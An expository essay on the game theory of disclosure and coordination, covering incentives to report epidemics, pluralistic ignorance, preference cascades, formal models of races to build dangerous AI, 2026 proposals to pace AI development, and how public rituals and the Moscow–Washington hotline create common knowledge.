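Suppose a country would lose 100 in an epidemic, and help would reduce the chance of one from 50 to 20 percent. The help is then worth 30 to the country. If reporting an outbreak brings the help but also restrictions that cause losses of 40, and silence brings neither, a country that counts only its own losses will conceal the outbreak. It will do so even if other countries would lose another 400 in an epidemic, in which case the help would reduce the world's expected losses by 150.

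Restricting trade with countries that have not reported an outbreak can make reporting more attractive. If a country already loses 15 from its partners' trade restrictions, reporting adds only 25 to its losses, so it reports. Countries often take such precautions. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry from sixteen countries before bird flu had appeared in them. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan 2011), the published version of the model, also concludes that not all sanctions discourage reporting.

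The WHO and the trading partners could try to improve matters with promises and threats, but these are hard to believe. Once a report arrives, each partner wants to protect itself, whatever it said beforehand. The WHO wants to stop the epidemic, so it will help even a country it had threatened not to help.

A country that would not report an outbreak also has less reason to look for one. In the model, it cannot control the disease by itself, so it gains nothing from detecting an outbreak and spends nothing on surveillance. Nobody then notices the outbreak, including the government that would have concealed it.

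Better tests can make a country more likely to conceal an outbreak, because they change how its partners respond to both reports and silence. Suppose the test is right nine times out of ten when it indicates an outbreak. Help is then worth 27 on average, and the country still loses 25 by reporting, so it reports. A perfect test would raise the value of help to 30. But if partners trusted reports more, they might tighten the restrictions that follow one, raising the country's losses from 40 to 45. They might also find silence more reassuring and relax their precautions, lowering its losses when it doesn't report from 15 to 10. The country would then lose 35 by reporting, so it would keep quiet. Malani and Laxminarayan present this as a possibility, not a general rule.

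There is some evidence that governments respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports of meningitis to the WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. From 1988, pilgrims to Mecca faced vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported cases, especially among those that had reported relatively few before. From 1996, a report could bring vaccines, and reporting rose among countries that had not reported outbreaks before. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but the number of reports also depends on how much meningitis there was, so Laxminarayan and colleagues are right to say only that countries "may" respond to such incentives.

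### SARS and the rules of 2005

In November 2002, health authorities in the Chinese province of Guangdong told the national health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. These were cases of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until early February 2003. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, including visitors who travelled on to other countries. By May, there were 7,000 cases in 30 countries, and more than 600 people had died.

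Malani and Laxminarayan think an earlier report would have saved many hundreds of lives. The number is hard to establish, and a report alone would probably not have been enough, since the doctor travelled after China had notified the WHO. Outsiders still lacked access and details. Chinese scientists found evidence in February that linked the disease to a new coronavirus, but WHO teams could not visit Guangdong until early April and did not confirm the link until mid-April. The government may have delayed because it feared trade restrictions, or officials may have hidden bad news out of habit.

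Governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, and the new rules took effect in 2007. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. The WHO can follow up reports from unofficial sources, and other governments should not restrict travel and trade more than necessary. The rules make it harder for governments to stay silent and aim to reduce the losses a government suffers after reporting, but they contain no penalty for governments that ignore them. Soon after the revision, Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* named Iran, Nigeria, Sudan, Tunisia and Turkey among the countries that did not comply, and warned that other countries might play down outbreaks.

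Later outbreaks suggest that the rules only partly changed behaviour. At the end of December 2019, the WHO learned of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website, not from a notification by the Chinese government. This was within weeks of the first known cases, whereas SARS had taken months. But Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January 2020 that the disease, later named COVID-19, was spreading between people. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa against the WHO's advice. News of an outbreak now gets out sooner, though the internet may have contributed as much to this as the regulations, and a government that reports an outbreak can still expect penalties such as travel bans.

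### When everyone is worried and nobody says so

People may also fail to act on a danger that most of them already suspect. In pluralistic ignorance, members of a group behave alike in public, and each wrongly assumes that the others have fewer private doubts about that behaviour.

The standard study is by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993), who asked American college students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports that students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, and even than their friends. They also overestimated how uniform other students' opinions were. Each student knew the doubts behind their own behaviour but could see only how others behaved.

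Over time, the men in the study moved their own attitudes towards the norm they mistakenly perceived. In a separate study by Prentice and Miller, men and women who wrongly thought their views were unusual showed signs of alienation from the university. In an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz (1986), almost two thirds of students said that occasional drunkenness was acceptable only if it did not interfere with grades or responsibilities, and fewer than 20 percent chose a more permissive statement. But over 60 percent thought that a more permissive statement described the general attitude on campus.

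The same mistake could keep both sides pressing on in the restraint game. Suppose East and West each privately think there is a 20 percent chance of disaster if both press on. To hold back itself, each then needs to be only half sure that the other will too. But if each takes the other's activity as proof that the other sees no danger, it will think the other needs to be three-quarters sure. Each will then expect less restraint than it should, even though neither has lied or hidden a document.

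Schroeder and Prentice tested whether exposing the mistake changes behaviour. At Princeton, 452 new students attended one of two kinds of group discussion about alcohol. Some groups discussed the evidence that students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, while the others discussed how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, students from the first kind of group reported drinking significantly less than those from the second. The discussion seems to have worked mainly by weakening the pressure to conform. However, the students reported their own drinking, and only some of them answered the later questionnaire.

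### How one voice can bring out the rest

People who know that others share their worry may still fear being the first to say so. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls it preference falsification when people express a view in public that differs from their private view, the one they would express in a secret ballot. He used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. The exiled Ayatollah Khomeini, who later replaced him, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest.

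In Kuran's model, a person who publicly takes a side gains more approval the more people are on that side, but suffers psychologically for being insincere. People ignore their effect on the outcome, because one voice hardly changes it. A simple version has ten engineers at an unsafe dam, each with a private worry *x* from 0 to 1. The share of the ten who have spoken out is *s*. Speaking out is worth *s* + *x*, and going along with the official line is worth (1 − *s*) + (1 − *x*). An engineer therefore speaks out once *s* is at least 1 − *x*. Someone with a worry of 0.8, for example, waits until two of the ten have spoken out.

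The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) called this tipping point a person's threshold, and called people whose threshold is zero "instigators". The table compares three possible groups of ten engineers. In each group, eight have a worry above one half and would say in a secret ballot that the dam is unsafe.

| Group | Colleagues who must speak before each engineer will | Engineers who speak out |
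|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 7, 8 | None |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 7, 8 | All ten |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 7, 8 | One |

In group B, the first engineer speaks unprompted and the second follows. After two have spoken, two more do, then another four, and then the last two. Group A differs from group B only in that one engineer is slightly less worried, but nobody speaks. In group C, the first engineer speaks and nobody follows. A manager who knew that eight of the ten were worried could not predict which of these would happen.

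The last two engineers in group B joined the outcry because silence had become unpopular, not because they were privately worried. An outcry can therefore exaggerate how much worry there was beforehand, just as the earlier silence hid it. Kuran argues that this is why revolutions look inevitable afterwards, when people's hidden grievances have come into the open. His *Now out of Never* gives a similar account of the East European revolutions of 1989, in which people who hid their opposition misled one another about the chances of an uprising.

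Surprise is weak evidence for the model, since nobody had measured the thresholds in advance and other explanations could account for it. Some experimental evidence supports sudden tipping. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* reports a study by Damon Centola in which four dissenters in a group of twenty failed to change a social convention, but five in another group of twenty converted everyone. That experiment concerned conventions, so it does not show that people reveal a hidden worry in the same way.

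### A public statement and a private poll

A single public statement can start the cascade in group A. Suppose a retired inspector says at a staff meeting that the dam is unsafe, and the engineers count this as one voice. The two engineers who were waiting for one voice then speak, which makes three. Three voices are enough for four more engineers to speak, and soon all ten have spoken. Most of them may already have believed what the inspector said. In group C, the inspector would supply the missing second voice.

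A secret ballot would show that eight engineers are worried without identifying any of them. If the manager keeps the result private, the engineers are in the same position as before. If each engineer receives the result in a separate letter and does not know that the others have it too, each learns that the worry is widespread but still sees nobody speaking up. An engineer who is waiting for two colleagues to speak first has no new reason to expect that they will.

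Reading the ballot result aloud at a meeting is more promising. In Kuran's model, what people say publicly depends on how much support they expect each side to have, so if the engineers now expect each other to speak, they can all safely do so at once. But they could also all keep expecting each other to stay silent, because voting in a ballot does not commit anyone to speaking.

The Princeton students learned about their peers' real attitudes together, in the groups they lived with, so each knew that the others had seen the same evidence. Learning this together may have helped, but the results don't show whether it did, because no group in the experiment received the evidence privately.

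## Races for a dangerous technology, and when transparency helps

Although engineers at an unsafe dam may all become safer once they learn how worried their colleagues are, competitors racing to build a dangerous technology do not always become safer by learning how far the others have got. A team that learns it has a comfortable lead has time to be careful, but one that learns a rival is close behind may drop its precautions to stay in front. Economists and political scientists have modelled such races, mostly with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. Some offer historical illustrations, but nobody has yet tested these models on real races, so they show which assumptions lead to which results, not how likely those results are.

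### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

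A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Ability matters more when the maximum *μ* is large, because teams then usually differ in ability by more than any of them could gain by cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. What they do depends on what they know.

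- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** If both choose full safety, each wins half the time. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55 percent of the time, but its AI would then fail one time in ten, so its average payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.49. Both teams stay fully safe.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Each sets its safety at half its capability. Against a rival that does this, a team wins with probability *x* − *s*, so its payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is *x*/2. The more capable team always wins, and a disaster follows one time in three.
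- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it gives up all precautions. The stronger team can then keep only as much safety as it has lead. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. The average over all possible pairs is about 42 percent.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Importance of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | Both known |
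|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, because learning that it is weak gives a team a reason to gamble. Learning the rival's capability as well usually adds to the danger. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. If they know both, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, which is much more common than both being weak when capabilities vary widely.

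The last row is an exception. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that knows it is at least 0.5 ahead takes every precaution, because the other team would rather let it succeed than risk a disaster by competing. A quarter of pairs are that far apart. If teams cannot see each other's capability, even the most capable team limits its safety to two thirds in case its rival is nearly as good.

More competitors also make the race more dangerous in most cases. In the second row, having five teams instead of two raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60 percent, even if no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them, but acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities could make trust harder to build.

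A team may not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. This describes companies that can measure their models' progress from month to month less well.

### When luck matters

In that model the highest score always wins, so the smallest advantage is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for two states developing a military technology. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

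1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 5 and 98 percent if *m* is 20.

Publishing capabilities makes states compete harder if it shows they are close and less if it shows they are far apart, because a state far behind sees little chance of catching up and a state far ahead has little to fear. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. If a small lead settles the race, two close rivals each have much to gain by giving up a little more safety, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. If luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by giving up safety. The main danger is then a weak state that takes risks because it cannot see its rival's capabilities and assumes it is behind, and public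 knowledge reduces this danger.

In a simulation with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge became the more dangerous of the two once *m* passed 6. But openness does not always add much danger. For the same values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which assume that the better performer always wins, give a chance of disaster of about 49 percent either way.

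Each version of the model has only one equilibrium of the kind that Emery-Xu and colleagues study, so there is no safer one for the sides to coordinate on. Information matters only because it changes what each side gains by cutting corners. In the restraint game, by contrast, common knowledge could help both sides reach the better of two equilibria.

A race probably becomes more decisive as the technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It worked in secret, spent heavily, and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller and others were not entirely sure they had ruled out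 igniting the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is useful early in a race and that secrecy may be safer near the end.

Ignorance of a rival's weakness also drove the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the work continued after Germany was clearly losing the war, so fear of a German bomb was not the only reason for haste.

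### The missile gap

In October 1957, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He wanted the United States to think it was too far behind in intercontinental missiles to compete, and to give way on foreign policy. The US Air Force did think the country was far behind, and privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. But the United States hurried to build its own missiles instead of giving way. In 1961, when it had 40, it discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4.

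Emery-Xu and colleagues use their model to explain why the boast backfired. A state has a reason to take risks if it only suspects it is weak, but no reason to race if it can see it is hopelessly behind. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly sharing its capabilities. But this would have revealed its weakness, which a government trying to win concessions by looking strong had good reason to hide.

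The dates fit this explanation only in part. The United States had more than a thousand missiles by 1965, so nearly all of its build-up came after it had learned the truth. Some of these missiles may have been ordered earlier, but an exaggerated view of Soviet strength can hardly explain all of them. The case also concerns how many weapons each side built, whereas the model is about cutting corners to be first with a new technology. The case therefore supports the claim that boasting about hidden strength can spur a rival on more than it supports the claim that hidden capabilities make development less safe.

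An example of the opposite effect came the same month. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority in the American satellite programme. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, revealing its progress, and the United States sped up and launched its own satellite in January 1958. In the model, close rivals speed up in this way when they can see each other's progress. But Sputnik's launch overlapped with the missile scare, so it is hard to say which the Americans were responding to.

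### Stopping when each firm can see the other

In the models so far, each side makes a single choice about safety and cannot react to the other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same constant speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. It can strike only while at least one firm is still advancing, as if the leading technology might at any moment cross a hidden threshold.

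In an invented example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25 percent. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes, starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every year. The race then passes through three stages:

- While the hazard is below 0.25, both firms do better if both continue.
- Between 0.25 and 0.5, both would do better if both stopped, but either would continue if the other stopped. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.
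- Above 0.5, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too, as in an assurance game.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop as soon as the hazard reaches 0.5. At that point, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone, so either firm can bring about a joint stop without an agreement. The same was true in the restraint game when East could see West's choice before making its own.

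Fudenberg and Koh prove this for a wide range of profits and hazards. Under perfect observation, the technology in every equilibrium advances at least to the point where a monopolist would stop, and no further than the point where a firm level with its rival would gain nothing by advancing alone. In the example, the two points are the same.

The race is still dangerous with this limit. If the firms chose jointly, they would stop after about 1.3 years. Instead they go on for another year, during which the chance of a disaster is about 30 percent. Even the joint choice would count only the firms' own lost profits and ignore the harm to anyone else.

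The result also assumes that a firm that stops cannot resume, and that the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If firms could resume, each could threaten to do so, and the race might go further or end sooner. If the danger remained after both had stopped, firms would care about how fast it was growing instead of how large it was, so a severe but steady danger would not make them stop.

### When the news arrives late

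A firm may stop without its rival noticing, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that the rival finds out after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that has stopped falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster.

In the main numerical example, the effects of progress on profits are the same as above, but the hazard is constant at 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. A firm that does not stop has a disaster after one unit of time on average. Measured in multiples of a firm's current profits, a joint stop is worth 10 to each firm, racing until disaster is worth 1.18, and stopping alone against a rival that never stops is worth 0.74.

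If the rival will stop once it hears the news, stopping first is better than racing forever as long as the news takes less than 15 units to arrive on average. At an average delay of 15 units, the news has only a 6 percent chance of arriving before a disaster, but that is enough because a joint stop is worth far more than a race that is certain to end in disaster.

When news is slower, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, although stopping together remains one too. When news is faster, each firm hopes the other will stop first, because the firm that stops second ends up with the more advanced technology, so both may go on too long. This advantage shrinks as detection speeds up, and once detection is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay.

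### When the rival may never stop

A bigger problem arises when a firm cannot be sure its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that keeps racing whatever happens. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational.

Two rational firms can avoid a race in two ways. They can stop together at an agreed moment, each trusting the other to do the same without waiting for proof. Or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it hears the news. The level of trust then determines what can happen:

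- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- With intermediate trust, rational firms may stop together immediately, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.
- With high trust, racing for ever cannot be certain in any equilibrium, and it becomes less likely as trust rises.

Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because its rival will follow sooner. But it undermines an agreement to stop together, because a firm loses less by racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped.

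In the next table, which uses the same numerical example, each firm has about an 8 percent chance of facing a rational rival. The payoffs follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average delay | Stop at the agreed moment | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race for ever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Stopping together or racing |
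| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | One firm may stop first |

With a long delay, waiting for proof is worth less than stopping as agreed, so the agreement holds. If better detection cuts the delay to 1, waiting becomes the more attractive option, and the agreement collapses because each firm would wait for the other. Neither firm would stop first, since that is still worth less than racing. Stopping first becomes worthwhile once the delay falls to about 0.56, which makes an early stop possible again without the agreement.

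The restored guarantee is weaker than the original. At a delay of 0.5, the model guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most 90 percent. Immediate news would lower that limit only to 30 percent, and more trust would help far more than faster news.

Even an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational is enough to base an agreement on here, because racing is almost worthless when a disaster is due within one unit of time. As in the restraint game, a firm that saw less danger would need to be more confident that its rival is rational.

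### Keeping pace with safety research

AI companies can slow down without stopping for good, and research may make a given level of capability safer over time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes both possibilities in a second model. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI systems, advances at a fixed speed *g*. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only if at least one firm's capability is above the threshold.

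To race is to develop at full speed. To pace is to keep level with the threshold. Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *b* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, there are three regions:

- **Racing only:** the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).
- **Racing or pacing:** the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*.
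- **Pacing only:** the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*a*.

These regions describe equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same limits apply to a suitable average of the hazard.

Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is 1, *g* is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3. The limits are 0.5 and 1. For two firms that start level with the threshold, pacing together forever is worth 0.400 times current profits. At a hazard of 0.4, racing together is worth 0.417 times current profits, so both firms prefer to race. Neither would gain from an agreement to pace, even if everyone kept it, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The public might well want them to slow down, but the firms count a disaster only as the loss of their own profits.

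At a hazard of 0.8, racing is worth only 0.357, and both firms would rather they both paced. Racing is still an equilibrium, however. If two firms are level and one will race whatever happens, the other would only fall behind by slowing down. It would not reduce the danger, because the faster firm determines how far technology is ahead of safety. What each firm expects of the other matters most in this region.

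When the hazard is above 1, a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, because a short period of safety is worth more to it than the part of its lead that it loses. It is then no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed in all circumstances.

Faster safety research favours pacing because it lowers both limits. If *g* rose to 0.75, the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

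Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms that are already too far ahead of safety may not return to pacing, because waiting for safety to catch up means giving up growth while the danger continues. At a hazard of 0.8, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety research could catch up within about 0.1 units of time.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies can develop more capable AI systems internally before they release them. In an extension of the model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a system only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. Each firm keeps to the safe pace until it sees that its rival has gone faster, and then it races. A firm that cheats can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead afterwards.

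For the same values as before, the formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any delay |

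At a hazard of 0.8, if rivals detect cheating after a delay of 0.35, a firm that cheats gains a lead that makes its profits about 19 percent higher than they would be without it, just enough to make up for the greater danger. At a hazard of 0.6, cheating is less dangerous, so rivals must detect it about four times as fast to deter it.

The delays are in abstract units of time, not months or years. At a discount rate of 3, profits one unit away are worth only 5 percent as much as profits today, so one unit must stand for a long period. The table shows how strongly the permissible delay depends on the danger, not how quickly real companies would need to reveal their work.

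The extension also assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and endangers nobody. If unreleased systems can cause a disaster, hidden progress is more dangerous than the model implies. A firm that knew this might also be less tempted to race in secret.

Faster detection never hurts in this model, although it could in *Racing to Ruin*. Here both firms are known to be rational and can change speed at any time, so faster detection lets a firm punish cheating before the cheater has gained much. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again and may be facing a rival that will never stop, so faster detection makes it more attractive to wait for the other firm to stop first.

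In the earlier models, Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues examine what happens when rivals learn each other's capabilities. The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh deal with a different kind of transparency, which is whether rivals can see each other stop, slow down or speed up. Learning that a close rival is strong can be a reason to cut corners, but seeing that it has slowed down can be a reason to slow down too.

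### A sprint at the end

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two states racing to deploy an AI that can do all human cognitive work, and argues that verification could calm the race at first but make it more dangerous later. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival will not be ready for years, the leader has time to work on safety. But if monitoring shows that the leader is about to succeed, the trailing state may deploy an unsafe system rather than lose everything.

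Tan argues this point in words rather than deriving it from the paper's mathematical model. The point agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' conclusion that openness is more dangerous near the end of a race. Both arguments assume that the winner gains far more than the loser, and Tan treats the race as nearly winner-take-all.

In the mathematical model, a state might deploy a system even when it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose the system is worth 60 if it works, costs 10 to deploy and has an even chance of causing a disaster worth −100 to each state. Deploying it is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10, or −30. But a state whose rival deploys first gets none of the benefits and faces the same risk of disaster, which is worth −50. Each state would therefore rather deploy than let the other deploy first. Tan calls the range of values for which this happens the "suicide region".

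The harm from the disaster appears in both figures, so it does not affect the comparison between deploying first and second. Tan concludes that even a much larger disaster would not deter the states. This follows only if one of them is certain to deploy. If neither does, each gets 0, which is better than −30. The states are then in an assurance game. A state that could still deploy first would do better to hold back if it were at least 40 percent sure that its rival would never deploy. If the harm were 200 instead of 100, it would need to be only 20 percent sure. A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, provided each state thinks the other might also hold back.

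Tan contrasts this race with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is a stable equilibrium if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Observing a moratorium would then serve each player's own interest, as long as that player expected the other to observe it too. Tan replies that once a race is under way, each side assumes the other will keep accelerating. The disagreement is therefore largely about what rivals believe about each other, and a credible public commitment could change those beliefs.

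Sharing the benefits would make the final sprint less likely, because the state behind would have less to fear from losing. In the example, if the loser received about 45 percent of the benefits, neither state would deploy sooner than the two would jointly want. Tan also considers a financial penalty for deploying a system without a safety certificate. To have the same effect, the penalty would have to be twice one state's loss from the disaster, which is impossible if the disaster is global. A smaller penalty would still help. Both remedies need someone to enforce them, and the model has no authority above the states that could do so.

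### The calls to pace AI development in 2026

In 2026, several leaders of AI companies described their position in much the same terms as these models. Fudenberg and Koh quote two who spoke at the World Economic Forum in January. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

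In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on pacing AI development. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

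The news agency ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, reported that Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In early October 2026, these voluntary commitments were less than a month old, too recent to show whether they would affect anyone's pace. The other two steps also depend on rivals and governments.

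A company's public support for pacing is weak evidence that it intends to slow down, because a company that hopes to race on while its rivals slow down can call for pacing too. Accepting evaluators is stronger evidence, because they could find out if the company was racing in secret. Fudenberg and Koh recommend evaluators for this reason. They mention the AI evaluation organisation METR, which could track a company's internal progress and so shorten the delay before rivals learn of it.

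An evaluator can have this effect only if rivals learn what it finds and believe it. An evaluator that reports only to a company's managers may make the company's systems safer, but it leaves competitors as uncertain as before. Publishing everything is also risky, because companies that learn they are almost level may cut corners to get ahead. It might be safer if the evaluator publicly confirmed that a company is keeping to an agreed pace but did not reveal how capable its unreleased systems are. None of these models covers that arrangement, and it could be hard to achieve because rivals might infer a company's capabilities from its pace.

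## How common knowledge is produced, and when it does harm

When an evaluator working inside an AI company reports to the company's rivals, each rival may also need to know that the others have received the report. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies create this kind of knowledge, because each member of the audience receives the message and sees the others receiving it.

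### What makes an event public

An event is public in this sense if it cannot happen without everyone concerned knowing that it has happened. In terms of Aumann's cells, this means that in every state where the event happens, each person's cell contains only states where it happens. Moving from cell to cell therefore never leads to a state without the event, however many steps are taken, so the event is common knowledge whenever it occurs.

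Suppose an inspector speaks to delegates from East and West through headphones. Both hear every word, but either could have switched off their own headphones, so West cannot rule out that East heard nothing. If the inspector instead speaks aloud at a small round table, each delegate sees the other listening, and West can rule that out.

Chwe noticed that people in many cultures hold ceremonies and meetings in inward-facing circles, where everyone can see everyone else's face. In Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison, the panopticon, by contrast, a guard in a central tower can see every prisoner, but the prisoners cannot see each other, so they may all have the same grievance without it becoming common knowledge. Chwe's account also gives a reason for the repetition in rituals, which is that someone who has heard a line five times can be fairly sure that nobody else missed it.

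Some of Chwe's evidence comes from television advertising. A new kind of computer is more useful if many other people buy it too, so a buyer wants to know that others have seen the advertisement. Apple introduced the Macintosh in 1984 during the Super Bowl, the American football championship, which viewers knew much of the country was watching. Chwe found that companies selling goods of this kind tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and to pay more per viewer. This fits his argument, though a popular programme may also give a product prestige.

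An organiser can easily overestimate how public an event was, as the US Navy did in 1962 with its instructions to Soviet submarines near Cuba. Rival governments rarely meet in person, so they rely on other arrangements to create common knowledge, each of which can fail in a different way.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took many hours to transmit and translate. The American and Soviet governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct line, which entered service on 30 August. It carried text rather than speech, and each side wrote in its own language, so that leaders had time to think and translators were less likely to mishear. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier.

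A direct line makes a message known only to two governments. As in the example of the false report of an attack, a single message over a fairly reliable line can give both sides enough confidence to hold back, without confirmation. Operators at both ends also exchanged test messages every hour, which gave both sides recent evidence that the line worked. A government that sent an urgent message therefore had little reason to fear that the message was lost.

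The line had its first serious test in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean might have taken these for the start of an American intervention. President Lyndon Johnson therefore told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. A government planning an attack could have sent the same message, but Soviet and Egyptian forces could soon have detected the lie by watching where the aircraft went.

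Two days later, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance. The line could carry threats as easily as reassurances. Johnson replied, and also moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, evidently because he thought words alone would not show his resolve.

In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the Moscow–Washington hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter told a television interviewer that this was false. Brezhnev's reply had arrived without difficulty, but Carter had no reason to believe it.

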